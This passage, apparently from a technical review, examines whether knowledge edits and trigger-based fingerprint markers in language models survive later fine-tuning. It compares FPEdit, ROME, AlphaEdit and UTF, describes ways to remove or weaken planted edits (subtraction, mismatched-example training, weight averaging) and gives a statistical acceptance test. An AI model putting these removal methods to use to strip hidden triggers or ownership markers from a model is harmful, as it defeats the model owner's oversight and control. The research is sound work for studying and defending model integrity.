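| Prompt | An exact, unusual phrase | A statement or question about a real subject |
| Key | Computed from the trigger alone | Follows the usual methods, which average over varied contexts |
| Later training | 45,000 to 156,000 instruction examples in total | Two or three passes through 170,000 commonsense examples |
| Learning rate | Not stated | 0.00001 to 0.00005 |

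Wang and colleagues' ablation, an experiment that swaps out parts of the method, tested whether the markers worked before any later training, so it doesn't show which difference matters for durability. FPEdit succeeded 100% of the time with its natural-language triggers but only about 7% of the time with garbled ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on the natural-language triggers reached 72.8%.

Wen and Zhang's ROME edits faded after instruction training even though each model contained only one edit, so neither the small number of edits nor the instruction training is enough to explain the result. AlphaEdit's formula can't be the whole reason either, since Cheng and colleagues used it too.

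The main remaining candidate explanations are the context-free keys and the unusual triggers and answers. Computing the key from the trigger alone makes it match the key at test time exactly. Averaging over varied contexts gives a slightly different key, so the edit may add less than its full residual. But ROME's edits did not last even though they were strong at first.

The triggers are the more likely explanation, because the same ten markers also lasted when Wang and colleagues inserted them by direct fine-tuning, without any computed key. Their average success rate was 72.8% before later training and 74.3% after LoRA fine-tuning. The reported average after full fine-tuning is 78.0%, but it is unreliable. Its three scores for Mistral-7B are identical to those of another method, and they include 66.3%, although testing ten markers ten times each should give whole percentages.

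Fine-tuning text probably contains little that resembles an isolated phrase such as "CHEMICAL EPONYM", so its inputs may overlap less with the trigger's key. The phrase also has no well-known true answer that training could strengthen. However, an unusual trigger doesn't guarantee that a marker survives. Another method, UTF, makes markers from tokens that rarely appeared in pretraining. Its markers worked 89.5% of the time at first but only 25.0% after full fine-tuning, which also shows that the training was strong enough to erase some markers.

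Differences in the amount of training could still contribute. Cheng and colleagues' models were trained on between 2 and 11 times as many examples (calculated here), and without FPEdit's learning rate we can't compare the likely sizes of the updates. A better test would insert ten markers and ten ordinary facts into the same model, compute the keys for half of each group without varied context, and then train the model once, so that every edit undergoes the same training.

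FPEdit's results may not help people who correct facts, even if its triggers explain those results. A model's owner can keep a trigger secret and always send it in exactly the same form, but users ask about facts in their own words, so an editor can't replace a natural question with an unusual phrase.

### Removing an edit

Anyone with a clean copy of the original model can find the edit E by subtraction and remove it exactly. Before later training, this restores the original weights W. After later training adds an update U, subtracting E from W + E + U leaves W + U, though U may include changes that training made in response to the edit (derived here). Subtraction takes almost no computation, but it requires the right copy.

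Without one, further training is an unreliable way to remove an edit. The corrected figures above don't support restricting that training to the edited layers, and doing so makes the model worse at its new task. Part of an edit can also keep working however long training continues. Wang and colleagues tested a method that tries to erase markers without knowing them, by training the model on deliberately mismatched examples. Under this method, FPEdit's success rate fell from 100% to 81% after ten passes and to 77% after thirty, and was still 77% after fifty.

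Averaging the weights with those of a related clean model weakens the edit directly. When Wang and colleagues averaged a marked Llama2-7B with its chat version, 99% of the trigger tests still succeeded at a ratio of 8 to 2, but only 58% did at 7 to 3. At 7 to 3, the edit is multiplied by 0.7 and the underlying weights become 30% chat model, so either change could have contributed to the drop. The drop does suggest that the markers can withstand only a limited amount of averaging. Anyone who uses this method also has to accept a mix of the two models.

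When no clean copy of the model exists, the weight-based methods of Youssef and colleagues can often reverse an edit without the prompt used to make it. Anyone who uses them should then test the suspected answers in several phrasings.

### A worked acceptance test

An editor should set the rule for accepting a trained model before seeing its results. For example, an editor who has made several thousand factual corrections might require that at least 90% of those that worked before training still work afterwards. That threshold suits corrections that are easy to repair, but an edit that prevents serious harm needs a stricter one.

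The editor picks 300 working edits at random and counts how many still produce the right generated answer after training. If the observed share is p̂ and the sample size is n, the 95% Wilson interval for the true retention rate is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

This interval works better than the usual "plus or minus two standard errors" when the rate is near 100%. For 300 edits and a threshold of 90%, it gives these rules (calculated here):

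- **281 or more still work:** accept the model, because the whole interval lies above 90%.
- **259 or fewer still work:** reject it, because the whole interval lies below 90%.
- **260 to 280 still work:** the result is inconclusive, so test another 900 edits and accept if at least 1,101 of the 1,200 work.

If the true retention rate is 95%, the model passes the first stage about 88% of the time. If it is exactly 90%, the chance of passing at either stage is below 5%. Small samples can't support such a decision. With the 50 edits in Wen and Zhang's tests, only a perfect score would pass. With FPEdit's ten markers, even a perfect score gives a lower limit of 72%. Testing each trigger ten times doesn't help, because there are still only ten markers.

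Training runs also vary, so the editor should repeat the training with at least three random seeds if the budget allows, and require every run to pass. The same 300 facts should also pass in a second phrasing. Testing a sample of pretrained facts and checking the score on the new task will show whether training has damaged the model more generally.

Suppose 249 of the 300 edits still work. That is 83.0%, with an interval from 78.3% to 86.8%, so the model fails. For an edit to a single layer, the editor can then examine the 51 failures by comparing the layer's output with the intended value v:

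1. If the output is still close to v, the cause lies in later layers. Replay or a new edit is the natural remedy, since protecting the edited matrix would not help.
2. If the output is wrong, feed the old key into the trained matrix. If this restores v, the key has drifted, and the next training run should freeze the earlier layers.
3. If the old key also gives the wrong output, training has changed the matrix's response to it. The next run should freeze that matrix or project its updates away from the key.

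To repair the current model, the editor has to test all the corrections, because about 17% of those outside the sample have probably failed too. They can then redo the failed edits using the new keys and residuals, and repeat the acceptance test on a fresh sample. The repaired model's score on the new task should not fall by more than a limit set in advance. If it does, a memory-based editor may be a better choice. Wen and Zhang describe one, SERAC, which stores corrections outside the model and consults them when a question falls within their scope, so later training can't overwrite them.
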